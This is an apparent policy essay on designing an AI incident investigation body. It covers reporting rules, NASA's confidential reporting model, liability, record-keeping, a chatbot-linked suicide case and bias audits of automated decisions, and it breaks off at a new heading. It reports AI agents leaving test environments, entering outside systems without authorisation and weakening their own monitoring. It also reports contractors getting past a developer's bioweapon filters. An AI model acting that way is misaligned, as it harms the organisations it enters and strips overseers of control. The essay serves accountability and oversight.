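The first version of a company's mandatory report to an official needs only a few facts: which model acted, when, on whose systems, and whether the activity has stopped. The deadlines in the American laws and bills generally start when the developer discovers the event, so a developer that never reads its test transcripts may never have to report. The law could also require developers to search their records on a fixed schedule and to tell the body how many runs they searched and how. Otherwise, the body couldn't tell whether a lack of reports meant that nothing had gone wrong or that developers hadn't searched.

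Penalties matter too. In October the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate reports and called them "not optional", but PJ Media points out that its statement named no penalty. Hoefer writes that the force has since assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a reporting process. A defence official could plausibly receive reports of hacking, but is a poor choice for reports about consumer chatbots.

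The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wants mandatory reporting to stay narrow. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that a broad definition of what must be reported would produce so many reports that officials would miss the serious ones, and that a vague one would lead each company to report different things. The forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. It also objects to deadlines so short that companies would have to report before working out the cause.

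The objection to short deadlines applies only if the first report has to explain the event. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". A body could ask for a brief notice within days and an analysis months later. The worry about the volume of reports is harder to answer, but a short notice takes little time to read, and if reporting near misses stays voluntary, the companies will decide which ones the body learns about.

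Reports on single events are not enough to detect everyday harms, which may show up only in totals. US car makers already send the road safety regulator quarterly counts of the complaints, warranty claims and death and injury claims they receive. A chatbot company could likewise report how many conversations its filters flagged for self-harm, and a seller of hiring software could report selection rates by group. A company with poor filters would report fewer flagged conversations, so the body would have to check the filters before comparing companies.

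### Voluntary confidential reports

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is the usual model for a voluntary reporting channel. It began in 1976, after a 1974 crash showed how easily a warning could stay inside one airline. The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself, but pilots and air traffic controllers did not trust it because it could fine them or suspend their licences. It then asked NASA to take over, since NASA knows aviation but has no power to punish pilots. NASA runs the system through a contractor, and the FAA pays for it.

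Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin attendants send NASA written accounts of something unsafe, with their names on a detachable strip. Analysts read each account and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, return it to the reporter and keep no copy. They remove details that could identify a person or an airline before the account goes into a public database. If an account describes a hazard that needs quick attention, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.

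The stamped strip gives pilots a reason to write. The FAA may learn of a violation in some other way, and it can still put the violation on the pilot's record. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and did not show a lack of qualification or competence.
- The pilot sent NASA the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.
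- The FAA has not found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement. The programme does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department, without removing the names.

NASA does not verify most reports, and filing is voluntary, so the number of reports does not measure how common a problem is. The immunity covers only FAA penalties, so an injured passenger can still sue the pilot or the airline.

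In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 organisations, proposed something similar for AI agents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as a precedent but describes it as analysing flight accidents, the one kind of event its protections exclude. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, made a related mistake in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). He said NASA's system could draw on flight recorders and compared them with an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and records what it does. NASA collects written accounts, and the NTSB reads flight recorders.

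Members of SAFE would report any case in which an AI system accessed an outside system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses. A developer could not excuse itself by saying that its agent had believed the target was simulated. The draft sets these deadlines:

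| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Reports on its repairs |

If the four business days ran from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 18 August. The Philadelphia tip might not have qualified, because the model filled in a form open to anyone.

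SAFE has no safe harbour. Axios reports that the alliance is relying on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing threat information, and that an Nvidia executive said there had been "very little pushback". But OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the most to disclose, had not joined when Cybersecurity Dive reported on the alliance.

Anonymity would also be much harder to provide than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of AI developers, so readers could often guess which one a report described. SAFE would take reports from companies, whereas NASA takes them from individuals. A company's lawyers would probably read the report first. An engineer who had left a test machine connected to the internet is in a position more like the pilot's, and investigators might learn more if an AI version of NASA's system took reports directly from engineers.

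Six companies already share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum. Under a March 2025 agreement, they exchange information on weaknesses in models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they learn only for safety and security. By the Forum's own assessment, the first year's results are promising, but it has yet to extend the arrangement to governments. For misuse, the public relies largely on what developers choose to publish. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, presents only some of the cases the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, so readers cannot tell from it how common such misuse was.

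### Complaints and whistleblowers

Public complaints are the main source for everyday harms. A parent can describe what a chatbot wrote and attach screenshots, and a body that reads thousands of complaints may notice that many concern the same product. But people cannot complain about a system they don't know exists, and applicants often don't know that software ranked them. Publicity also skews which harms get reported, because a famous case prompts others to come forward while less newsworthy harms go unreported. The body would therefore need staff to read the complaints and to look for groups that rarely complain.

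*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from the Stanford research centre CRFM, finds that independent testers lack legal protection and that no system exists for passing their findings to everyone who needs them. A tester who discovers that a prompt defeats one company's safeguards may have good reason to think it defeats others' too. The paper proposes a standard report form, legal wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research, bounties for flaws, and a central organisation to route the reports.

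Insiders can report incidents that no complaint would reveal. In one clear warning event, Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had used a flaw to get a key to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic closed the route within a day of learning of it, and nobody took the model's weights.

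Legal protection for insiders who report is patchy. California's SB 53 protects employees whose work is assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most staff and contractors. EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it may not protect an employee who reports something dangerous but lawful. An investigation body should be able to take reports from contractors and protect their identity. It would still need to check their reports, since an insider may have seen only part of an event or have a grievance against the company.

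### Subpoenas and preservation orders

A subpoena obtains the records an investigator knows to ask for, and usually only the investigator and the company see them at first. It can't uncover an event that nobody suspects, so it is most useful once a complaint or report has given the body a lead. In a discrimination case, it would obtain the employer's records on every applicant.

Requests without legal force are easy to answer selectively. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, released a second letter to Anthropic that repeats a question from 10 August about whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and whose job it was to review them. According to the letter, Anthropic's first response did not address this. An investigator would want that answer almost before anything else.

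But subpoenas are slow if a company contests them, and records can disappear in the meantime. According to a TechRadar article, logs are typically kept for 90 days. If that was true of the logs in Philadelphia and Australia, Philadelphia police had nine days left before theirs were deleted when Anthropic called, and Australia had six when OpenAI wrote. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and such logs would have been deleted by then. The body should therefore be able, on the day it first hears of an event, to order everyone involved, including the organisation that the agent entered, to preserve records, even if who may read them is still in dispute.

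### Candour and liability

Hoefer describes the difficulty with frank reports, which show other companies what failed but also show a plaintiff or prosecutor what the company knew and when. In its account of the Philadelphia tip, for example, Anthropic wrote that it had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Other developers could use that sentence to check their own tests, and a lawyer for the city could use it to argue that Anthropic had been careless. According to Fox 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, the police planned to review the report and were working with the city's law department.

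Developers argue that they will share less without protection, and they have some reason to be cautious. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The Frontier Model Forum writes that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, liability or harm to their competitive position, and that voluntary sharing should not itself create a duty to report. On this view, without protection, a near miss that hurt nobody would stay private, and the public would lose a warning without any victim gaining a remedy.

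People who have been harmed have good reasons to resist a safe harbour. Their lawsuit may be their only route to compensation, and the developer usually has the evidence. If a law sealed everything a company told the investigation body, the company could keep its most damaging facts from the court by reporting them. The threat of damages also gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic published a good deal in 2026 without a safe harbour, which weakens the claim that companies would stay silent without one, although nobody outside knows what they left out.

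NASA's system protects individual pilots from a regulator's penalties for mistakes that caused no accident, but it doesn't prevent lawsuits. That supports a narrower protection than developers might like. An equivalent rule for AI would waive fines for near misses that a company reported promptly, unless someone had died or been seriously injured, or the company had hidden the event.

US law also protects some analysis while leaving facts available. In a damages suit, a court may not admit the NTSB's report on probable cause, but lawyers can use its investigators' factual reports. A 2005 law similarly protects the analysis hospitals prepare for outside patient-safety organisations but leaves a patient's medical record open to the patient's lawyers. In an AI case, the same approach would protect an engineer's later thoughts on what the team should have done differently, while logs, instructions,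 dates and emails written before the investigation would remain available.

The boundary is hardest to draw for interviews. If an engineer tells investigators that she knew the test machine was online, the law could keep her interview out of court while letting the family's lawyer question her under oath about the same fact. The lawyer would have more work but could still get the evidence.

### Which records to keep

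| Case | Records | Main holders |
|---|---|---|
| Death or self-harm linked to a chatbot | Full conversations, including deleted ones; model version and standing instructions; filter warnings and what staff did about them | Developer, app company, user's devices |
| Discriminatory decisions | Data, scores and outcomes for every applicant, including those rejected; the cut-off and settings on each date; group data for comparison | Employer or bank, software seller |
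| Agent that leaves a test | Prompts, step-by-step traces and tool commands; credentials and permissions; network logs; copies of the model and test environment; staff messages about alerts | Developer, testing partner, organisation entered |
| Dangerous misuse | Conversations and account details; refusals and filter decisions; which safeguards were on | Developer, sometimes police |

The model itself belongs on this list because developers update and retire models often. Without the version that failed, investigators can't rerun the event to see how often the failure recurs or whether a proposed fix works.

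The voluntary federal guidance of October asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. According to a TechRadar article, the guidance covers monitoring of the model, the harness, the computer and the network but leaves out records of the accounts and access tokens an agent uses. The article also recommends keeping logs where the agent can't reach them, because agents have weakened their own monitoring before. Investigators can check the developer's version against the log of the system that received the agent's commands.

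Keeping records for a long time reduces ordinary users' privacy. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop saw a conflict between preserving prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. In 2025 a federal court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and the company objected on privacy grounds. An investigation body would need a narrower rule. Chatbot developers could keep a sealed copy of only those conversations that their filters had flagged as dangerous or that someone had complained about, and delete it after a fixed time unless the body opened a case. Developers' internal tests usually contain no customer conversations, so developers could keep all of those records for several years.

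## Investigating a death or self-harm linked to a chatbot

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents later found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his devices, and in August 2025 they sued OpenAI (Raine v. OpenAI). His death is probably the best documented of those linked to chatbots, but most of what the public knows about it comes from the two sides' lawyers. No court has ruled on whether the chatbot contributed to his death. An investigation body would have to examine the same material without starting from either side's version.

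### From the conversations to the release decision

In the *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed in October 2025, the parents allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant, that it gave him dangerous information, and that it discouraged him from leaving signs his family might notice. OpenAI replied in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had used selective portions of the chats. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Claims Journal (2025).

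Both accounts of the chats could be accurate. Over thousands of messages, a chatbot could refer someone to help a hundred times and still give a few replies that put him in greater danger. The investigator therefore needs the whole record in order, from both the company and the family's devices, since either copy may lack deleted chats. The parents allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but every referral to a suicide helpline may have added to that total. Instead of relying on word counts, it would be better to have two clinicians read everything separately, mark each reply as helpful, neutral or dangerous, and compare their marks.

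Investigators next look at the model's version and settings. Adam used GPT-4o with its memory feature switched on, which is the default and carries details from one conversation into later ones. His parents allege that this memory included his age. They also allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule that the model refuse questions about self-harm with an instruction to keep talking and let the user feel heard, and that in February 2025 it took the subject off its list of disallowed content. Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April.

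That sequence fits the parents' theory, but it would also fit a boy whose condition was getting worse for other reasons. The date on a guidance document also doesn't show when the model people were using changed. An investigator would ask OpenAI for the date of each update to the live model and check whether other users' conversations about self-harm grew longer at the same time. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so rerunning Adam's conversations would require a stored copy of the model.

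Adam's parents allege that OpenAI's filters flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April, yet the company's systems never ended a conversation. The last photograph he sent allegedly scored zero for self-harm risk. If this is right, OpenAI had two separate problems. A better filter might have caught the photograph, but it would not have helped with the 377 messages that the existing one flagged. For those, the body would want to know what a flag was supposed to trigger, whether any employee saw one, and who decided on that arrangement.

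Acting on flags is difficult at ChatGPT's scale. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The parents cite OpenAI's statement that its filter can be up to 99.8% accurate. If such a filter wrongly flagged 0.2% of everyone else, it would pick out about 1.6 million people, more than the 1.2 million who showed explicit signs. The company could hardly send someone to check on each of them. But a run of flags over four months, on an account that apparently belonged to a 16-year-old, is much stronger evidence than one flag, and an investigator could reasonably ask why it triggered no response.

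OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, puts weekly users above 900 million and describes new tests that simulate long conversations, but does not update that estimate of the share of users in danger. In October 2025 the company reported that its newest model had behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, tried ChatGPT for Teens on more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. According to the state of Oregon's lawsuit, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026), it offered no helpline or other resource a quarter of the time. The two tests used different prompts and standards, so an investigator would need to run the same test on both versions to know whether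 the product had improved.

The investigator also has to learn about the person. According to OpenAI's court filing, Adam told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Suicide researchers reconstruct a person's state of mind through psychological autopsy, in which they interview relatives, friends and doctors and read medical and school records. Its weakness is that knowing the outcome can change how relatives remember earlier events. The person's history matters for judging the chatbot's influence, but it doesn't excuse a failed safeguard, because self-harm safeguards exist for people already at risk. This history is also very private. OpenAI filed Adam's transcripts under seal, and his family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. An investigation body could read all of them and publish only what its explanation required.

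### The shortened safety tests

A consumer case can also lead investigators to the developer's internal safety decisions. The Raines allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved GPT-4o's launch to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. They say this squeezed months of planned testing into one week.

An unnamed member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, told reporters in 2024 that the evaluations were done in a single week. According to the Sun Journal, this person thought the week was enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners". Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), repeated the one-week claim to a Senate committee, and Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats it too.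 Both seem to rely on the same press reporting, so they add little weight to the claim.

The claim that testing was squeezed into a week is therefore fairly well supported, but its connection to Adam's death is not. The Decoder describes the rushed work as testing under OpenAI's new protocol for catastrophic risks. Such tests check for things like help with weapons, and another month of them might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would treat a troubled teenager over half a year.

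The design of the self-harm tests may matter more than the time spent on them. The Raines allege that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent it one prompt at a time, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. In court it has said that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, as reported in 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. An investigator could settle much of this by reading the original test plan and asking when staff first knew about the problem with long conversations and whether anyone proposed testing for it. The public record contains little on these points. OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's safety evaluations,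 almost three months after the launch.

Adam's death does not predict a catastrophe, but the launch date that managers set applies to every kind of test. If staff objections could not change the date in 2024, the body should ask whether they could now, when models are more dangerous in other ways. Neither of the boards proposed in Congress could investigate this question on the basis of a consumer death.

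### Comparing similar cases

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, about a year after Adam. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives his parents' account. They say he had no history of mental illness and used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, until he became interested in Stoic philosophy. They allege that ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism over the next three months, and that 23 days before his death, when he asked it directly about ending his life, it alerted nobody.

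If this account is accurate, such a failure can happen without many months of heavy use or an earlier illness. OpenAI had introduced parental controls in September 2025, between the two deaths. The investigator would want to know whether those controls covered Mathias's account, and whether the model he used shared GPT-4o's weakness in long conversations.

But comparing only deaths can mislead. Long late-night conversations may appear in every case file and be just as common among teenagers who came to no harm. Lawsuits are a particularly skewed sample, because a suit requires a family that found the conversations and a lawyer who thought the case could win. Of the eight cases in the first request to coordinate the lawsuits in one court, five concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).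 Chatbot near misses would give the body a useful comparison.

### Why counting deaths does not establish cause

By 1 December 2026 the coordinated cases against OpenAI numbered 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The number will probably grow. But there would be many deaths among users even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Suppose that 1.2 billion people use a chatbot each week and die by suicide at the general rate, which the World Health Organization puts at about 9 per 100,000 people a year worldwide. The expected number of deaths a year is:

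1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000

That is about 300 a day. Most of these people would have used the chatbot within a week or so of their death, simply because they used it weekly, and some would have told it how they felt. In a 2025 interview, Altman similarly estimated about 1,500 users a week. Such figures come from multiplying a general rate by a number of users, but people can easily mistake them for counts of deaths that the chatbot caused.

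The true figure could be well above or below 108,000, because users differ from the general population:

- **Age.** Chatbot users are younger than average, and in most countries suicide rates are higher among older people.
- **Country.** Rates vary several-fold between countries. The US rate is about 14 per 100,000. In a motion filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for the families put ChatGPT's weekly US users at 67.7 million in August 2025, which would imply about 9,500 deaths a year.
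- **Distress.** Lonely or depressed people may turn to a chatbot because of how they feel. The rate among heavy users could then be high without the chatbot having raised it.
- **Turnover.** The people who use a chatbot this week are not all the same people who will use it next month, so more people use it over a year than in any one week.

By the same arithmetic, if chatbots raised their users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 1,080 more people would die each year, many times the number of lawsuits. National suicide statistics often change by more than 1% from one year to the next, so nobody would notice the increase. A 1% reduction would be just as hard to see, and no family would know that a chatbot had helped to keep someone alive.

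OpenAI's 0.15% is also inconclusive. In US government surveys, about 1.4% of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year. We can't tell from these two numbers whether ChatGPT's users are unusual, because OpenAI's figure comes from a week of chats and the surveys ask people to recall a year.

### Designs that could show an effect

Researchers could use coroners' records to match each person who died with several living people of the same age, sex, area and medical history, then compare their chatbot use. The companies would have to supply the usage records, and the living people would have to consent. The main difficulty is that distress can cause both the chatbot use and the death. Comparing a person's last week with their own earlier weeks removes fixed differences between people, but it does not solve this problem, because someone whose condition is worsening may also use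 the chatbot more.

Changes unrelated to the user's state of mind are more informative. A company may release an update in some countries before others, suffer an outage, or retire a model. If hospital visits for self-harm rise after an update only in the countries that received it, the users' own distress is unlikely to explain the rise. The guidance change of February 2025 and the withdrawal of GPT-4o a year later are obvious candidates to study. Hospital figures would show only large effects, so the researchers would also want the company's own counts of flagged conversations, adjusted for any changes to the filter.

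A randomised trial would give the clearest answer, and software companies already show different versions of a product to random groups of users. A trial would need to follow about 18 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in the suicide rate. A large chatbot company has enough users, but it doesn't usually learn when one of them dies, so someone would have to link its accounts to death registers. Measuring whether users contact a helpline or tell a relative would be more practical. No ethics committee should let a company give people a version it believes to be dangerous, but comparing two responses that clinicians consider acceptable would be reasonable.

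To investigate a single death, the body can run the stored model on the same conversation many times, with the memory feature on and off and under the older guidance. These tests would show how often the product gives a dangerous reply and which setting makes one more likely. They could not show whether the reply the person received changed what they did.

### Three objections

Suicide usually has several causes, and OpenAI's defence relies heavily on this. An investigator can rarely prove that someone would have lived if a chatbot had answered differently, but many useful findings don't require that proof, and accident boards are used to events with several contributing factors. If filters detected growing danger for four months and nobody acted, the company has a failure to fix, whatever else was happening in Adam's life. The body should say how confident it is about each factor, because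 a grieving family or a newspaper may otherwise read any mention of the chatbot as a finding that it caused the death.

Lawsuits may also make chatbots worse for people in distress. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the Raines want the court to require age verification, parental consent for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and professor of public health at Brown University, warned in Fortune (2025) that risk-averse lawyers might have chatbots refuse any question containing the word suicide. Some people would then lose the only place where they had been willing to talk. The lawsuits may also discourage companies from keeping records, because the company's own flags on Adam's messages are now evidence against it.

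This is a good reason to have an investigator whose analysis is not used in damages suits. The body could test whether it is safer to end a conversation or continue it carefully, whereas a court will consider that question only as it bears on the product and the person before it. Still, litigation may already have done some good. OpenAI published its admission about long conversations on the day the Raines sued, and its parental controls followed within weeks.

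The third objection is that courts and regulators are already dealing with these cases. Judges can compel documents and sworn testimony, and dozens of lawsuits may eventually reveal more about GPT-4o's launch than a small public body could, but that could take years. In February 2026 the San Francisco court joined the Raine case with 11 others and paused all of them until a trial judge was assigned. The Raines had opposed this and OpenAI had supported it. By December the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which matters because strict product liability applies only to products.

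A case can also end without a court deciding whether the chatbot contributed to the death. The mother of a 14-year-old who died after using Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, brought one of the earliest of these suits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that it settled before the court reached the merits. In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025, and their estates are suing OpenAI in separate courts. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that a federal judge let both suits continue because what may have caused one death need not have caused the other.

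### Who investigates now

| Who | What they can do | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Demand information from companies; sue over unfair or deceptive practices | A duty to explain any individual death |
| State attorneys general | Demand documents; sue for penalties and changes to the product | A reason to publish causes if the company settles |
| Coroners and medical examiners | Establish how a person died | Usually, access to the model and people who can test it |
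| Child-death review panels | Read files from several public agencies; recommend prevention measures | Adult cases; compulsory access to a developer's records |

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which can lead to a public report on common practices but isn't meant for reconstructing what happened to one person.

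State attorneys general have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight more states followed on 14 October, and Oregon sued in November for at least $2 billion. The October suits concentrate on whether OpenAI misled parents about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that they also cite whistleblowers on inadequate testing and the break-in at Hugging Face. Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Some state lawyers therefore already blame chatbot harms and escaped agents on the same management. But they are advocates and will look for evidence that supports their claims.

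American coroners and medical examiners mostly record the cause and manner of a death, without examining its wider circumstances. Coroners in England and Wales can examine those circumstances. In 2022, after hearing evidence from Meta and Pinterest, one found that online content had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. He wrote to the companies and the government about preventing other deaths. A similar inquest into a death linked to a chatbot would need someone able to test the model.

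Child-death review comes closest in spirit to an accident board, because it looks for ways to prevent deaths rather than for someone to blame. In North Carolina, local teams of health, police and social services staff review children's deaths, and a state task force recommends changes in the law. State law gives the teams access to medical, police and social services files. They could notice that several children had confided in a chatbot if someone had recorded it. But conversation logs stay with the company unless the police or the family have already obtained them, and child-death review would not cover three of the five people whose deaths appeared in that first request, because they were adults.

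None of these institutions can order a developer to preserve a model in the week after a death, compare the developer's records with those of its competitors, and publish an account of what failed. Mathias Habib's family waited three months for information while Lebanese police examined his devices. Even a finished police file would not contain OpenAI's test results, the history of its filters, or the number of other users who had received similar replies.

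## Investigating discriminatory automated decisions

From December 2020, dozens of Dutch parents complained to the country's human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, that the tax authority had discriminated against them when it investigated them for possible childcare benefit fraud. They suspected that their foreign origins had played a part, but they had no proof. The authority's letters didn't explain why it had chosen them, and judges who heard appeals examined the written grounds of a decision, not how the authority had picked the family for a check. Even parents who saw their own files often couldn't find out what had prompted the check, according to the institute's summary of its inquiry, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten*.

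An unfair refusal looks just like a fair one. Suppose a hiring system selects 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another. It rejects 800 of every 1,000 people in the second group, but would have rejected 700 at the first group's rate. About one in eight of those rejections comes from the gap, but no rejected applicant can tell whether theirs is one of them, so an investigator has to look at many decisions together.

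### Comparing two groups

The investigator must first decide which decision to study. A hiring system may rank the applicants, a recruiter may read only the top 50, and a manager may pick one. It is better to compare older and younger applicants at each stage, because the final hires alone would not show whether the ranking kept older applicants out of the top 50 or the manager was biased against them.

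Discrimination law usually specifies which groups it protects, such as women or people over 40, but the organisation that made the decisions may not know which people belong to them. The Dutch government told parliament, in an answer published in the official gazette, Officiële bekendmakingen, that its benefits office held no data on ethnicity or origin. The investigator may need to get such data from another public body.

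The records must cover everyone the system scored, including the people it favoured. Statistics Netherlands found that nearly half of the applicants recognised as victims of the benefits affair were born abroad (cited in College voor de Rechten van de Mens, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, 2022). This figure proves little until we know what share of all benefit recipients were born abroad.

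With complete records, the investigator can compare the rates. In the hiring example the ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a ratio below four-fifths suggests a selection method is hurting one group, so this system would fail. But the ratio takes no account of how many people applied. The standard error is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce between two groups treated alike. With 1,000 people in each group and an overall selection rate of 25%, it is:

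√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 0.019

The actual gap of 0.10 is about five times the standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With only 50 people in each group, the standard error rises to 0.087, and a fair system would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

| People in each group | Selection rates | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
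| 50 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 30% and 27% | 0.90 | 4.7 |

The last system passes the four-fifths test, but its gap is almost certainly real, and 300 people in the second group miss out on a place because of it. An investigator should report both the size of a gap and how certain it is.

Sample size limits which cases a body can take up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 30% and 20%, it needs about 290 people in each group, and for a gap between 30% and 27% it needs about 3,600. The body could therefore investigate a benefits office, a large bank or a national employer, but it couldn't settle a complaint against a firm that had screened 100 people, even if the complaint was justified.

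An AI investigation body could pool hiring data from many small firms that use the same software, provided it compares applicants within each job before combining the results. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study, but most departments showed no bias against women. Women had tended to apply to the departments that rejected most applicants. Differences in where people apply can also hide a real gap when results are pooled.

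Screening many systems also produces false positives. If the body checked 100 fair systems and flagged any gap of two or more standard errors, about five would look biased by chance. It should treat a flag as a reason to look at fresh data, not as a finding.

### Explanations, proxies and causes

A real gap may still have a legitimate explanation. Suppose two-thirds of the first group hold a certificate, but only a third of the second group do. In both groups, the system selects 40% of holders and 10% of everyone else. The overall rates are again 30% and 20%, but the gap disappears when the investigator compares people with the same qualification. The investigator then has to establish whether the job needs the certificate.

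If it doesn't, the certificate may be acting as a proxy. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the Dutch affair, defines a proxy as a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with a protected one, as a postcode may correlate with ethnicity. Deleting ethnicity from the data therefore doesn't make a system fair. With a stored copy of the system, the investigator can remove the suspected proxy and see whether the gap shrinks and whether the predictions get worse. If the gap shrinks and accuracy hardly changes, the organisation has little reason to keep the feature. The investigator can also submit pairs of applications that differ only in, say, the year of graduation.

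The cause of a discriminatory decision may lie in the data, the design or the way people use the system. Anthony May, an employment lawyer quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, describes software that learns from successful staff who all went to elite universities and played lacrosse. A designer could choose a poor target, such as how long past employees stayed, which may penalise women who left to care for children. Or the software may rank people reasonably, but a recruiter may never read past the first page. The seller would have to fix the first two problems and the employer the third.

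### A bank cleared: Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder posted a similar complaint. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry and published the results in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

The regulator obtained data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints. Its own statistical unit ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. It also read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and had Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, explain each decision it had made about them. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar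 outcomes, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination.

The inquiry also explained why couples had been surprised. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. The card didn't allow a second user on an account, so each spouse had to qualify alone. The regulator added that pressure to launch by a set date had made matters worse, as the bank seemed unprepared for customers who wanted an explanation.

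The finding covers only people with "equivalent credit characteristics." If past discrimination lowered some women's credit scores, comparing people with equal scores leaves that effect out. The regulator acknowledged that scores can reflect past discrimination, but it published neither the raw approval rates nor the regression results, so readers can't see how large the gap was before the adjustment. An investigation body could easily avoid this problem by publishing both.

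### A tax office's fraud checks

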